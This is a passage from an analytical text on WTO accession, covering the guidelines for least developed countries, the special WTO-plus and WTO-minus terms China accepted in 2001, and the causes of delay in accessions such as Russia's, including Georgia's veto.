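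The data are also of little use for studying the toughest negotiators. Kennard left out the members of the European Union, which negotiate as a bloc. The United States, Canada and Japan sit on every working party, so their membership does not vary between accessions. For China, the collection contains only 73 questions, while Brotto and colleagues count 3,029.

Trade still mattered in Kennard's results. Unexpectedly, members were more likely to join an applicant's working party if they bought more from it, but no more likely if they sold more to it. This need not contradict Pelc, since exporters with a strong interest may have joined at the start, before the period Kennard's test covers.

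### The guidelines for least developed countries

The main limit on members' demands applies only to the least developed countries. In December 2002 the General Council adopted the *Guidelines for accession of least-developed countries*, noting "with concern" that no such country had joined under Article XII since 1995. Members promised to "exercise restraint" in seeking concessions on goods and services, but the guidelines did not specify how much. Members also agreed not to require these countries to join the optional agreements on government purchasing and civil aircraft.

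Members added numbers to the accession guidelines ten years later, after a larger plan had failed. In 2011 the least developed countries had asked for duty-free access to rich markets, cuts in cotton subsidies and other benefits. The United States and some other developed countries wanted to add more topics, and the talks broke down. According to the South Centre, some members then turned to the guidelines to have something to offer the least developed countries.

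The least developed countries proposed benchmarks based on the average tariff ceilings of those among them that were original WTO members. Several developed countries preferred the averages of recent entrants, which were much lower. The final decision, the WTO's *Accession of Least-Developed Countries* (2012), falls between the two:

| | Least developed original members | Least developed recent entrants | 2012 benchmark |
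|---|---|---|---|
| Average ceiling on farm goods | 79% | 32% | 50% |
| Average ceiling on other goods | 44% | 23% | 35% |
| Share of other goods with a ceiling | 48% | 100% | 95% |

The South Centre concludes that the developed countries largely got their way. They did on farm goods and on the share of products with a ceiling, but the average for other goods ended up slightly closer to the least developed countries' proposal.

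A least developed country applying to join need not open service sectors that no existing least developed member has opened, and it may phase in its services commitments. Members promised not to reopen a package once the Secretariat had circulated the merged schedules for checking.

An average is a sensible limit because it addresses the problem that merging creates. Without one, each member can push down tariffs on the products it cares about, and nobody is responsible for the total. With a target average of 50 percent, an applicant that accepts lower tariffs on some products can ask for higher ones on others. For example, if it accepts 5 percent on a tenth of its farm products, it can set the rest at 55 percent.

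But the decision also states that the benchmarks "do not stipulate minimum or maximum bound tariffs". Members keep the right to negotiate over individual products, and a footnote confirms that the talks remain bilateral. The least developed countries had wanted to replace bilateral talks with a single multilateral negotiation and to allow exceptions to the benchmarks only in unusual circumstances. The United States reportedly objected that this would take the "negotiations" out of the negotiations. Bond and colleagues calculate that the change might not have helped the applicants, but their model leaves out the private pressure a large member can put on a small country.

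One trade diplomat told the Third World Network, an advocacy group, that the new guidelines were "stupid and of no use" and would constrain the applicants further.

### Did members show restraint?

The first least developed countries to join under Article XII, Nepal and Cambodia, did so in 2004, after the guidelines took effect. This leaves no earlier group to compare the entrants with, so nobody can say what terms they would have received without the guidelines.

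The least developed countries that joined the WTO later accepted lighter terms than other entrants, but much heavier terms than the least developed countries that were members from the start. They made an average of 27 commitments on rules, against 46 for other entrants, and Pelc's results also point to some restraint by members. But their average tariff ceiling on farm goods was less than half that of the original least developed members, and they had to set ceilings on all their other goods, while the original members had done so for about half of theirs. The South Centre is comparing them with the original members when it writes that members "clearly did not restrain themselves". It also cites a 2004 UNCTAD report, which found that the commitments of Cambodia and Nepal significantly exceeded those of existing members. The South Centre's comparison is closer to the guidelines, under which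 members are to take into account what existing least developed members have committed to.

The commitments were also very similar from country to country. The WTO's 2021 annual report on accessions, *WTO Accessions*, lists 38 policy areas and shows how many of the nine least developed countries that had joined by then had made commitments in each. All nine had made them in 17 areas, including price controls, state enterprises, customs valuation and intellectual property. Many of these commitments may only repeat general rules. Still, the guidelines promised terms fitted to each country's needs, and the pattern suggests something closer to a standard list.

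Little seems to have changed after 2012. Liberia, which joined in 2016, accepted 31 commitments on rules, more than the average for its group. This did not breach the benchmarks, which cover only tariffs and services. Entry did not become much faster either. The five least developed countries whose terms members had approved before the benchmarks took 12.7 years on average, and the next four took 12.3. This is a weak test, because much of the later group's waiting time fell before 2012. Over the whole period, least developed countries took about three years longer to join than other applicants, although the guidelines were meant to speed them up. This is probably partly because their administrations are small and have few trade lawyers.

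### Are the terms unfair?

Green and Le wrote *The excessive cost of WTO admission* (2004) from Hanoi while Viet Nam was still negotiating to join. They argued that the "negotiating grind" made a mockery of the WTO's commitments to development. They objected that individual members can ask an applicant for concessions beyond what the rules require in return for their support, and that a poor country cannot join without the support of the most powerful members.

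The terms of some poor entrants support this. The South Centre reports that recent least developed entrants had agreed to join a convention on plant breeders' rights, to privatize companies or to treat foreign investors like domestic ones, none of which the WTO agreements require. Vanuatu confirmed that it would not discriminate against foreign suppliers in larger government contracts, although it had not joined the optional agreement on government purchasing. Other entrants accepted what trade lawyers call "WTO-minus" terms, giving up rights that existing least developed members keep, such as the right to subsidize exports.

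Incumbents reply that they are only bringing applicants up to the rules that every member follows. That is a fair description of many commitments. For example, an applicant that promises to value imports for customs in the standard way accepts a rule that already binds other members. But it isn't a fair description of the plant breeders' convention or the lost right to subsidize exports. Nor does it fit tariffs, because no general rule sets a ceiling at 8 percent rather than 15.

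A better defence is that the concessions benefit the countries that make them. Evenett and Primo Braga (2005) note that opening a market brings lower prices and a wider choice of imports. Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, argue that states gain more from membership when they had to make greater changes to join. This weakens the claim that strict terms harm entrants, but it does not justify every demand, because exporters in the member countries choose which products to press for and have no particular reason to choose those that would help the applicant most.

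Incumbents can also argue that a newcomer should make concessions in return for decades of tariff cuts by others, but GATT members did not ask this of the former colonies that inherited their terms. The argument also doesn't explain why poor entrants should have lower tariff ceilings than rich incumbents. When members set the benchmark of 50 percent for farm goods, Iceland's average ceiling was 109 percent and Norway's was 131 percent, according to the Third World Network (2012). Neither country had to lower its ceiling when a least developed country joined.

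## Extra obligations: what China accepted

WTO members have different tariff ceilings by design, but in principle the same general rules apply to all of them. When China joined in December 2001, its accession protocol broke with that principle by setting a long list of rules for China alone. Earlier entrants had accepted very few such terms.

### Fifteen years of negotiation

The Republic of China was one of the GATT's 23 founders. After it lost the civil war in 1949, its government held only Taiwan and could no longer apply the agreed tariff cuts on the mainland, though exporters there still benefited from other members' cuts. Henry Gao (2021), in *WTO Reform and China*, recounts that the United States threatened to end most-favoured-nation treatment over this. The government in Taiwan then withdrew from the GATT in May 1950. The new People's Republic said nothing about the withdrawal, even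 after it took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971.

China's interest in the GATT grew after it began market reforms in the late 1970s. On 10 July 1986 it asked to resume its old place rather than join as a new party. The government that had withdrawn China from the GATT no longer ruled the mainland, so it arguably had no right to do so. China still had to negotiate, and in March 1987 the GATT created a working party to examine its request.

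Western governments were accommodating at first because they hoped China's example would encourage change in other communist countries. By early 1989 the working party was ready to draft a protocol. Then the Chinese government crushed the student protests that June, Western countries imposed sanctions, and the working party did nothing for two and a half years.

The talks resumed in 1992, when the Communist Party made a "socialist market economy" its goal. Douglas Newkirk, a US trade official, objected that the GATT "was not written with a Socialist Market Economy in mind". China's bargaining position had also worsened. The Cold War was over, so China had lost its value as a reformer inside the communist bloc. Former Soviet republics also wanted to join, and Western governments increasingly saw China's terms as a template for those republics. Chinese exports had begun to worry producers in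 both rich and poor countries. The Uruguay Round was also adding services and intellectual property to the rules, two areas in which China had little experience.

China hoped to finish negotiating in 1994 and become an original member of the WTO. When that failed, the head of its delegation, Gu Yongjiang, announced on 20 December that China would no longer request meetings. Work stopped for most of 1995. On 7 December 1995 China applied again, this time under Article XII, and its GATT working party became a WTO one.

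According to the WTO's *Report of the Working Party on the Accession of China*, the group met 20 times before this change and 18 times after it. It did not meet between July 1998 and March 2000, and the most important negotiation took place outside it, in bilateral talks with the United States that led to a deal signed on 15 November 1999. Unlike most such deals, this one also covered rules, especially those on anti-dumping duties and other protection against imports. *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* (Qin, 2003) points out that the final protocol copied the deal's language on rules almost word for word. The United States had therefore negotiated much of the text that governs China's relations with all the existing members.

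China then reached a deal with the European Union in 2000 that emphasized cars, telecommunications, insurance and distribution. Settling the details took another year. The European Commission's *EU welcomes conclusion of work in Geneva to ensure China's accession* (2001) identifies the terms for life insurance companies as the last issue of interest to the EU, which negotiators resolved that September. Ministers approved the whole package in Doha on 10 November, and China became a member on 11 December 2001. The working party had gone without meetings for about five of the 15 years.

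### What each side wanted

The incumbents wanted access to a market of more than a billion people and feared competition from its factories. They also worried that China would cut its tariffs and then keep imports out by other means. Some told the working party that market access would lose its value unless China also made firm commitments on rules. Others were concerned about the state's influence over what Chinese companies bought and sold.

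President Jiang Zemin's three principles were that the WTO would be incomplete without China, that China should join as a developing country, and that its rights and obligations should balance. Gao concludes that China failed to achieve most of this.

In the negotiations, China claimed all the special treatment that WTO agreements offer developing countries. Some members replied that its size, rapid growth and transitional economy called for a "pragmatic approach", and they went through the agreements one by one. China accepted a "de minimis" level of 8.5 percent for farm subsidies, instead of the usual 10 percent for developing countries. It also gave up export subsidies on the day it joined, although developing countries could keep some until 2003.

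On market access, China agreed to lower its average tariff from 43 percent to 10 percent by 2005. The average had already fallen to about 15 percent by 2001, while the talks were still going on. China also opened more than 100 of 160 service sectors, about as many as the major developed countries had.

### Special rules for one member

These market access commitments were large but ordinary in kind, and China could renegotiate them later. Qin explains that rules of conduct are different because they bind all members alike and are extremely hard to amend. A special rule for one member could therefore, unless it has an end date, last as long as the WTO does.

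Qin divides China's special rules into WTO-plus commitments and WTO-minus terms. In China's case, a WTO-minus term loosens a limit on how other members may treat Chinese goods, so China is less protected than they are. In much of the remaining text, China confirms existing rules or gives up exceptions for developing countries. Some trade lawyers also call giving up these exceptions WTO-minus.

Earlier entrants had signed a standard protocol of no more than two pages. China's has 11 pages of main text and nine annexes, and it makes 143 paragraphs of the working party report binding. That is the safest figure for China's commitments, because the report lists those paragraphs and the protocol refers to the list, though it leaves out the clauses of the protocol itself. Other counts differ widely. The highest is 685, from GAO's *World Trade Organization* (2002), a study by the US Congress's audit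 agency that counts every promise in the two documents separately. A third of the 685 concern the regulation of imports.

### The WTO-plus commitments

Before it joined the WTO, China allowed only about 35,000 Chinese companies to import and export. The general agreements protect imported goods from discrimination but do not give every company a right to trade. Section 5 of the protocol, in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), adds this right, stating that within three years "all enterprises in China shall have the right to trade in all goods". Foreign companies have the same right, even if they have neither invested nor registered in China. The exceptions are goods that the state may keep trading itself, including 84 imported products such as grain, tobacco and fertilizer.

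WTO rules generally let governments tax exports, but section 11 requires China to "eliminate all taxes and charges applied to exports", except those on products listed in an annex and fees that the GATT allows. This commitment has no end date, and neither do the other WTO-plus commitments described here, except the yearly review.

The clauses on transparency are the most detailed. Every WTO member must publish its trade laws, but it must invite comments on new ones only in certain cases, such as some technical standards, and need not translate them. China must allow time for comments on all its trade measures before they take effect, except on matters such as national security, though officials may ignore the comments. It must normally answer requests for information within 30 days, even those from private individuals. It must also translate every trade law and regulation, including local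 ones, into English, French or Spanish within 90 days of putting it into effect. More than 20 national bodies and the provinces can issue such rules, and Qin thought China would almost certainly break the promise to translate them all.

Members must also let traders challenge official decisions before an independent tribunal. The general agreements make allowances for countries whose legal systems are incompatible with this, and they do not always guarantee a further appeal to a court. China's protocol makes no such allowance and guarantees an appeal to a court "in all cases". China must also annul local rules that conflict with its obligations, whereas the general rule requires central governments to take only "such reasonable measures as may be available" to them.

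Other commitments concern the state's role in the economy. GATT rules require state trading enterprises to buy and sell on commercial grounds. Paragraph 46 of the WTO report extends this duty to all "state-owned and state-invested enterprises", whether or not they trade abroad. The government also promised that it "would not influence, directly or indirectly, commercial decisions" by these companies, except as WTO rules allow. The protocol does not define a state-invested enterprise, so the promise could cover any company in which the state holds shares.

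Section 9 requires China to let market forces set prices in every sector, apart from listed exceptions such as tobacco, medicines and postal services. Qin considers this the most significant of China's obligations, because the general agreements assume a market economy without requiring one.

Foreign companies had complained that China made them share technology in return for permission to invest. The general agreement on investment measures covers only conditions that affect trade in goods, such as a duty to buy local parts. Section 7 of the protocol bars Chinese authorities from making approval depend on "performance requirements of any kind", including technology transfer and research in China. Under paragraph 49 of the report, the terms of a transfer "would only require agreement between the parties to the investment". This rules out an official condition, but if a company hands over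 its technology because an official has hinted that it should, the transfer will still look voluntary.

Finally, China accepted closer monitoring. WTO members review one another's trade policies at intervals that depend on their share of world trade, which for China would have meant every four years. These ordinary reviews do not serve to enforce obligations. China accepted a "Transitional Review Mechanism" that checked its compliance every year for eight years and once more in year 10 (2011). Sixteen WTO bodies each examined the parts within their remit, and then the General Council reviewed the whole and could make recommendations. China's first ambassador to the WTO, Sun Zhenyu, later complained that the mechanism was discriminatory.

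### The WTO-minus terms

The WTO-minus terms deal with the ways in which a member may protect its producers from imports:

| Subject | Usual rule | Rule for Chinese goods | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-dumping duties | Compare the export price with prices or costs in the exporting country | Importing member may use prices or costs from elsewhere | 11 December 2016 |
| Safeguards | Require "serious injury" and apply to imports from all members | Require only "market disruption" and may apply to China alone | 11 December 2013 |
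| Duties against subsidies | Measure the subsidy against market conditions in the exporting country | Importing member may use conditions elsewhere if there are "special difficulties" | None |

Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually its price at home. If this harms producers in the importing country, that country's government may charge an anti-dumping duty to offset the difference. The general rules already make an exception to the use of home prices for countries where the state monopolizes trade and fixes all prices. China no longer fit that description, since by its own figures the market set prices for about 95 percent of retail goods. Without a special clause, importing countries might have had to accept Chinese prices as the normal value.

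Section 15 let importing members use a method not based on Chinese prices unless the producers under investigation could "clearly show that market economy conditions prevail" in their industry. This option "shall expire 15 years after the date of accession", but it could end earlier if China qualified as a market economy under the importing member's own law. Governments later disagreed about what the expiry meant.

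The United States had classified China as a non-market economy since 1981, so in section 15 China accepted an existing practice, with a time limit. GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2006) describes the method. Officials multiply the quantity of each input the Chinese producer uses by its price in a surrogate country, most often India. They add overheads and profit to get a normal value and compare it with the export price.

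Suppose a Chinese company sells a steel chair for $7.50 at home and $8 in the United States. Under the usual method it is not dumping, because it charges more abroad. Surrogate prices can change the result, as these invented figures show:

| Per chair | Chinese prices | Surrogate prices |
|---|---|---|
| Steel, 5 kg | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Labour, 2 hours | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| Electricity, 10 kWh | $0.50 | $1.00 |
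| Overheads and profit, 25% | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Normal value | $7.50 | $10.00 |
| Export price | $8.00 | $8.00 |
| Dumping margin | None | 25% |

The margin is the $2 gap divided by the $8 export price, or 25 percent. The margin depends heavily on the choice of surrogate country. If officials picked a country where the steel for one chair costs $8 and the other prices are the same, the normal value would rise to $12.50 and the margin to 56 percent. The company could not have avoided either duty by looking at its own costs.

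Actual duties suggest that the country-wide rate hurt Chinese exporters more than surrogate prices did. GAO examined 25 products on which the United States had imposed duties against both China and at least one market economy between 1980 and 2004. Chinese companies that received their own rate faced an average duty of 53 percent, compared with 55 percent for companies from market economies. Chinese companies that did not take part in the investigation, or failed to prove their independence from the government, got a country-wide rate that averaged 98 percent, while the comparable rate for market economies averaged 37 percent.

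In a case about a violet pigment, for example, three Chinese companies faced duties of about 6, 27 and 45 percent, while all other Chinese producers faced 218 percent. Two Indian companies faced duties of about 10 and 50 percent, and all other Indian producers faced 27 percent. Section 15 does not mention country-wide rates. The averages also don't show what the Chinese companies would have paid if officials had used Chinese prices, because those companies may have dumped less than their competitors.

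A safeguard is a temporary limit on imports that are hurting domestic producers. Unlike an anti-dumping duty, it does not require unfair pricing. Under section 16, Chinese imports only had to be "increasing rapidly" and to be a significant cause of "material injury", or to threaten it. If consultations with China produced no agreement within 60 days, the importing member could restrict the goods. China could retaliate only after the restriction had lasted more than two years, or three if its exports had grown in absolute terms and not just relative to other supplies.

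One restriction could also lead to others. If the United States limited imports of Chinese bicycles, for instance, Canada could consult China or the United States and then impose its own limit, on the ground that the American limit was diverting bicycles to Canada. Canada would not have to show that the bicycles had already disrupted its market. A separate safeguard for textiles ran until the end of 2008.

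The subsidy rules have attracted less notice than section 15's clause on dumping, but they are permanent. Besides the outside benchmarks, section 10 lets members treat subsidies that go mainly to state-owned enterprises as "specific", or targeted at particular companies. Members can impose duties only against specific subsidies, so this makes it easier to act against them.

### Why China agreed

China's representative told the working party that membership fitted the country's goal of a socialist market economy and would increase growth. In *China's WTO Entry*, an article in the state magazine Beijing Review, trade minister Shi Guangsheng presents entry as proof of the government's determination to deepen reform. Joining could also make reform harder to reverse. Qin notes that once market pricing was a treaty obligation, it was no longer just a matter of domestic policy. A ministry or province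 that wanted the old system back would have had to argue for breaking China's commitment to every other member.

The history of China's reforms is better evidence of ministers' motives than their own statements, because they had to defend the deal at home. China had been moving toward a market economy for two decades, so many of the commitments fit the direction the government had already chosen.

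That explanation works only for the WTO-plus commitments. Surrogate prices and a special safeguard do nothing to lock in reform in China. China more likely accepted them as a condition of membership, and the end dates limited how long they would apply.

In return for these concessions, the main direct benefits to China were the right to bring disputes and a say in new rules. Gao argues that lower tariffs abroad mattered little, because bilateral treaties already gave China most-favoured-nation treatment from most of its trading partners. In Gao's view, the indirect gains were larger, as membership helped China become a centre of global supply chains.

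### A second class of member?

At the ministerial conferences of 1996 and 1998, before China's protocol was agreed, some members said that demanding more of applicants than of existing members was an abuse of economic power, and warned against creating two classes of members.

Qin turns this complaint into a legal argument that, under the rule of law, rules should apply generally and not single out one member. Special treatment for developing countries meets this standard because any developing member can receive it, but China's special rules apply only to China, and the members never explained, in hundreds of pages, why they were needed. Qin suspects the reason was China's importance in world trade, and asks how large an economy must be before it has to accept extra obligations.

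Bargaining also produced badly drafted law. In paragraph 18 of the working party report, China promises "the same treatment" to Chinese and foreign companies, without any limit. Paragraph 17 contains limits, but the protocol does not make that paragraph binding. It is also unclear whether the usual GATT exceptions apply to the investment clauses. WTO panels may have to fill such gaps, although they have no authority to add to members' obligations.

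Gao and Zheng (2017), in *The WTO-Plus Obligations*, reject the idea that there are two classes of WTO members. They argue that terms differ because members negotiate each accession separately, that the rules must develop over time, and that the extra obligations respect non-discrimination. They also say these obligations fill gaps in the general rules and promote the optional agreements.

Noting that terms are set case by case describes the practice Qin criticizes but does not justify it. The argument that the extra obligations develop the rules would be stronger if incumbents later accepted them too, but members recorded in the WTO report that the commitments were "solely those of China" and would not affect their own obligations. On non-discrimination, Qin accepts that China owes its extra obligations to all members equally. But the other members do not owe the same obligations to China,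 and the special safeguard expressly let them discriminate against Chinese goods.

Some of the extra terms are easier to defend than others. Henry Gao finds the WTO-plus commitments onerous but defensible, since gaps in China's legal and economic system could otherwise have let it evade its promises. He describes the WTO-minus terms as defensive, or even protectionist. Qin is more selective about the WTO-plus commitments, and thinks those on market pricing made sense for a country leaving central planning. But weak courts and unpublished rules were also common in developing countries that had no such obligations, and the investment commitments mainly served members whose companies wanted to invest in China.

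Qin's reasoning suggests that a special term is easiest to defend when it addresses a real difference between the applicant and other members, and expires once that difference is gone. Surrogate prices could meet this standard for as long as the state distorted an industry's prices, but it is hard to see how a safeguard against bicycles diverted from other markets could meet it.

Qin proposed similar guidelines. Applicants would not normally have to accept stricter rules than existing members. If special circumstances justified an exception, the protocol would have to include the reasons and an explanation of how the new rule related to the general ones. Voluntary promises in new areas, such as investment, would go in a separate document, and other members could enforce them through WTO disputes only if the applicant agreed. All special rules would appear in one place instead of being scattered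 through a long report.

Qin wanted members to make these changes before Russia and Ukraine joined. Both countries had joined by 2017, when Gao and Zheng described accession negotiations as "open-ended".

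## Why accession takes years: Russia and others

Accession talks have no deadline. Brotto and colleagues calculate that the talks take 9.3 years on average, ranging from 2.8 years for the Kyrgyz Republic to almost 20 for Kazakhstan and Seychelles.

The Kyrgyz Republic and Kazakhstan are neighbours, and both were Soviet republics until 1991. According to Pomfret's *Uzbekistan and the World Trade Organization*, Kazakhstan applied in January 1996 and the Kyrgyz Republic in February. The Kyrgyz Republic joined in December 1998, and Kazakhstan in November 2015. Both started with the same WTO rules and the same existing members, so these can't explain the 17-year gap between their accessions.

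Kazakhstan had more laws to change (412, against 155) and a larger market, which attracts more requests. During its talks it also formed a customs union with Russia and Belarus, and the tariffs it negotiated in Geneva clashed with those it shared with its partners. *Kazakhstan's Accession to the WTO* reports that the country's new tariff ceilings were below the union's common tariff on about 3,500 types of goods.

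An accession can therefore take years because the applicant is slow to reform, because members ask for a great deal, or because of a political conflict. Often all three apply, so it is hard to say how many years each added.

### Reforms and capacity

Jones and Gai (2013) observe in *Joining the WTO* that applicants seem to differ in their "capability or willingness" to gather information and make reforms. Capability depends partly on money and staff. Brotto and colleagues mention governments that struggle to pay for trips to meetings or to hire negotiators who know trade law. They also cite later work by Allee and Scalera, who found that states with better-resourced administrations had shorter and easier accessions, other things being equal.

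The Pacific state of Vanuatu took 16 years to finish answering questions. Its working party met only twice, so members' scrutiny can hardly account for all that time. Vanuatu had suspended its own bid for several years.

Even a capable government can lose the will to join. Mexico had nearly finished its GATT talks in 1979 when President López Portillo broke them off to show independence from the United States, and it joined seven years later. A WTO brochure (2015) puts the applicant government's commitment first among the factors that determine how long accession takes, though the WTO has an interest in that explanation because the alternative is to blame its members.

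### Do members learn to demand more?

Brotto and colleagues' country figures give only limited support to Jones's view that waits grew because incumbents learned to demand more. The 12 countries in their table that joined by 2000 took 5.7 years on average, and the 20 that joined later took 12.4. But the later group contains all the slow applicants of the 1990s, which would raise its average even if incumbents' demands had not grown.

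Grouping the same countries by the year they applied removes most of the difference. The 27 that applied before 1999 took 9.8 years on average, and the five that applied later took 10.2. The later five also made fewer commitments, 32 on average against 43, though all five have small economies. This comparison is also flawed, because it leaves out countries that are still negotiating. Including Ethiopia, which began in 2003, would raise the later group's average considerably.

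Statistical studies also disagree. Wong and Yu, in *Democracy and Accession to GATT/WTO*, find that countries that applied before 1995 took longer to enter the GATT than later applicants took to enter the WTO. Davis and Wilf (2017), in *Joining the Club*, find that countries that applied after 1995 negotiated for longer on average. Wong and Yu also find that large economies enter faster, although China and Russia, the two largest entrants, were among the slowest. Davis and Wilf find no clear link between size and speed.

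The claim that terms became stricter is therefore better supported than the claim that learning made accessions longer. Jones recommends returning to the more flexible requirements of the GATT, because the countries still outside the WTO are difficult cases.

### Who has a reason to delay

A member that asks for a lot may still want the applicant to join soon, since it receives the concessions only after entry. Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, argues that some members join a working party to have the option of delaying the applicant's entry, extracting concessions from it, or both.

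Suppose an applicant and a member both sell shirts to the United States. If the applicant faces a higher tariff because it is outside the WTO, the member benefits every year the applicant stays out. No concession in the applicant's own market can offset that benefit, because the two countries compete in a third market.

Neumayer tests the argument on which members have joined working parties since 1968. The theory is that a member will join if it and the applicant export similar products to similar markets, or if its trade with the applicant is large relative to its income and the two don't already have a preferential trade agreement. A member has less at stake if both countries have trade agreements with the same large economies. In an earlier draft covering 1978 to 2005, Neumayer (2010) found that dependence on trade with the applicant and export competition were both substantively important.

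The results show which members thought an accession mattered to them, but not what those members did once they had a seat. A country that fears competition might take a seat to bargain, and then bargain quickly. The motive for delay also depends on the applicant paying higher tariffs while it waits, and many applicants don't. The United States, for example, had given Russia its ordinary tariffs since 1992, and by 2013 it withheld them only from Cuba and North Korea. Neumayer's theory of delay probably fits the GATT years better than recent accessions.

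### Political alignment

Davis and Wilf argue that political ties explain who joins, and how fast, better than trade does. They studied 80 countries that had to negotiate their entry to the GATT or the WTO between 1948 and 2014, 62 of which had finished. They estimate how an applicant's chance of finishing in a given year varies with its level of democracy, its voting record at the United Nations, its alliances and its trade.

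Applicants that voted more like the United States finished accession sooner. Each extra point of similarity, on a scale from -100 to 100, was associated with a 1.1 percent higher chance of finishing in any given year. By this estimate, a difference of 38 points, about the gap between communist Bulgaria in the early 1980s and Bolivia over the Cold War decades, corresponds to a chance about one and a half times as high. Each point on a 21-point democracy scale was associated with a 3.7 percent higher chance, but this result is only weakly significant. Neither openness to trade nor the share of trade with members made a clear difference.

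Applicants that were closer to the United States also tended to face smaller working parties, cut their tariffs less and make fewer commitments.

Some of the individual histories in the study are more informative than the averages. South Korea had high tariffs and export subsidies when it applied to the GATT in 1966, but it had been assured that it would not have to liberalize much. The United States withdrew its demands on cars, and Korea joined in 1967 after three working party meetings. Poland joined the same year and kept its planned economy. Tariff cuts mean little where the state decides what to import, so Poland promised instead to import more from GATT members every year. Bulgaria, which was closer to the Soviet Union, did not apply until 1986, and its working party first met only in 1990.

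### Deliberate delay and hard cases

A country that votes against the United States is also more likely to have a state-run economy and laws far from the WTO's rules. Its accession may take longer because members are hostile or because it has more to change. Davis and Wilf account for income and openness to trade, but not for how far an applicant's laws were from the rules when it applied. They acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, and that the WTO's applicants are an unusual group of latecomers.

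A better test of who caused the delay would compare how long members took to send questions and agree on meetings with how long the applicant took to send replies and draft laws. The WTO's dated records of questions and replies could support such a study, although a member can also cause delay by asking for something it knows the applicant will refuse.

Iran's application is unusually clear evidence of deliberate delay because the United States blocked it before anyone had examined Iran's laws. Iran applied in 1996 and is still not a member. Until 2005 the United States refused to let the WTO create a working party, officially because it was still reviewing Iran's trade policies. The United States and Europe then dropped their opposition as an incentive in talks on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran itself took another four years to submit its memorandum. From 2011 to 2015 the working party did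 little because members would not agree on a chair.

Political support does not guarantee quick entry either. The United States urged Afghanistan and Iraq to apply in 2004. Afghanistan took 12 years to join, and Iraq still has not. Under the GATT, powerful supporters could excuse an applicant from most reforms, as they did with Korea. The WTO's rules cover more areas, so an applicant has a lot of work to do even when nobody opposes its entry.

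### Russia from 1993 to 2009

Russia applied to the GATT in June 1993 and joined the WTO in August 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Accession to the WTO and Its Implications for the United States* attributes the stops and starts in the process mainly to Russia's own politics and economy.

Russia submitted its memorandum in 1994 and spent 1995 to 1997 answering questions about it. Bilateral talks began in 1998, the year of a severe financial crisis. The country was coming out of central planning with high inflation and a shrinking economy, and President Boris Yeltsin had been in open conflict with parliament. *Decoding Russia's WTO Accession* (Fean, 2012) adds that the officials in charge lacked technical expertise.

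The talks sped up after Vladimir Putin became president in 2000. Russia passed many of the necessary laws, including a new customs code. In a 2002 speech Putin said that accession "is not an absolute evil and not an absolute good", and called the WTO a tool that strengthens those who know how to use it. But from 2003 the government took back control of much of the oil and gas industry and stopped other reforms. In 2004 it demoted its chief negotiator, Maxim Medvedkov, from deputy minister to department head.

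Russia nevertheless signed its bilateral deal with the European Union that year. According to Fean, the EU closed the bilateral talks in exchange for Russian support for the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty unrelated to the WTO's rules. Russia signed its deal with the United States in November 2006. By June 2009 it had signed most of the others, bringing the total to 53, more than any other applicant.

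By then Russia had less reason to hurry. Oil prices had risen, and energy exports rarely face tariffs, so its main exporters lost little by staying outside. World Bank economists estimated that membership would eventually raise Russia's output by 11 percent, but most of that gain would come from opening its service industries to foreign investors, which Russia could have done without joining. Membership would hurt industries such as machinery and food, and towns that depended on a single uncompetitive factory. Car production was especially sensitive, and in 2009 the government spent $1.7 billion to rescue the carmaker AvtoVAZ.

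By June 2009 the WTO Secretariat was merging Russia's bilateral deals. On 9 June Putin, by then prime minister, announced that Russia would abandon its separate application and join as a customs union with Belarus and Kazakhstan. No trading bloc had acceded before. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Russia's Accession to the WTO* (2009), a summary of a panel discussion, it was unclear what would happen to the 53 deals, and Kazakhstan would have had to change more than 3,000 tariff lines to match Russia's commitments.

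The three governments went back to separate applications that October. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the episode delayed accession by about a year. Observers read the announcement as either a way to stall or an attempt to win concessions, but either way Russia caused this delay itself.

### Georgia's veto

Georgia, which joined the WTO in 2000, was a member of Russia's working party. Because the working party decides by consensus, Georgia's objection was enough to stop its formal meetings, though the other members carried on informally. *Russia is finalising negotiations with the WTO*, by the Warsaw research institute OSW, dates the objection to 2006, although it is often associated with the war of August 2008. By 2006, relations had deteriorated sharply, and Russia had banned Georgian wine and mineral water.

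After the war, Russia recognized Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, as independent states. Georgia now wanted its own customs officers on the regions' borders with Russia. Russia could not agree without implying that the regions belonged to Georgia. It offered only to publish data on the goods crossing the border and to lift part of its import ban. It also argued that it was up to Western governments to change Georgia's mind.

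Switzerland began mediating in March 2011. By October Georgia was willing to accept international officers instead of its own, but the talks were still deadlocked. On 9 November the two sides signed an agreement under which a private company hired by Switzerland would monitor trade corridors covering three crossings, including those into the two regions, and neither government had to say whose border it was. "It's over. We've signed the document," the Georgian negotiator Sergi Kapanadze said, according to The Moscow Times' *Georgia and Russia Sign Deal Resolving WTO Disagreement*. The working party approved Russia's terms the next day, and ministers invited Russia to join on 16 December.

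The veto may have delayed Russia's accession by less time than it lasted. The EU announced an agreement on its last economic disputes with Russia on 21 October, only 19 days before the Georgian deal, and until then Russia could not have joined even with Georgia's consent. But the veto may also have slowed the other talks, since neither side had much reason to make painful concessions while Georgia could block the result.

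At a Carnegie panel in December 2009, Chiedu Osakwe, the WTO's director of accessions, and James Collins, a former US ambassador to Moscow, said that no single member was holding up Russia's accession. They argued that, in practice, one country finds it hard to resist all the others. Georgia resisted for five years, although the United States and the EU both wanted Russia to join, but it had to settle for less than it had demanded.

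Fean concludes that the obstacles to Russia's entry were more political than technical. The main evidence is that negotiators took only a few weeks in autumn 2011 to resolve disputes over meat quotas, food safety and car parts that had lasted for years. Washington wanted a success in its "reset" of relations with Moscow before the 2012 elections, and Russia wanted foreign investment after the financial crisis.

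If politics had been the obstacle, we would expect a rapid finish, but one can also follow years of technical work that leave only a few points open. Fean's argument is convincing for the last two or three years of Russia's accession. It explains less about the 1990s, when Russia still lacked the laws and officials it needed.

### What Russia accepted

Russia made 163 commitments by Brotto and colleagues' count, the most of any country in their table. Some went beyond the general rules, while others gave Russia more time or room than those rules allow:

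| Subject | General WTO rules | Russia's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic gas prices | No duty to charge market prices | Market prices for commercial users, with subsidies allowed for households |
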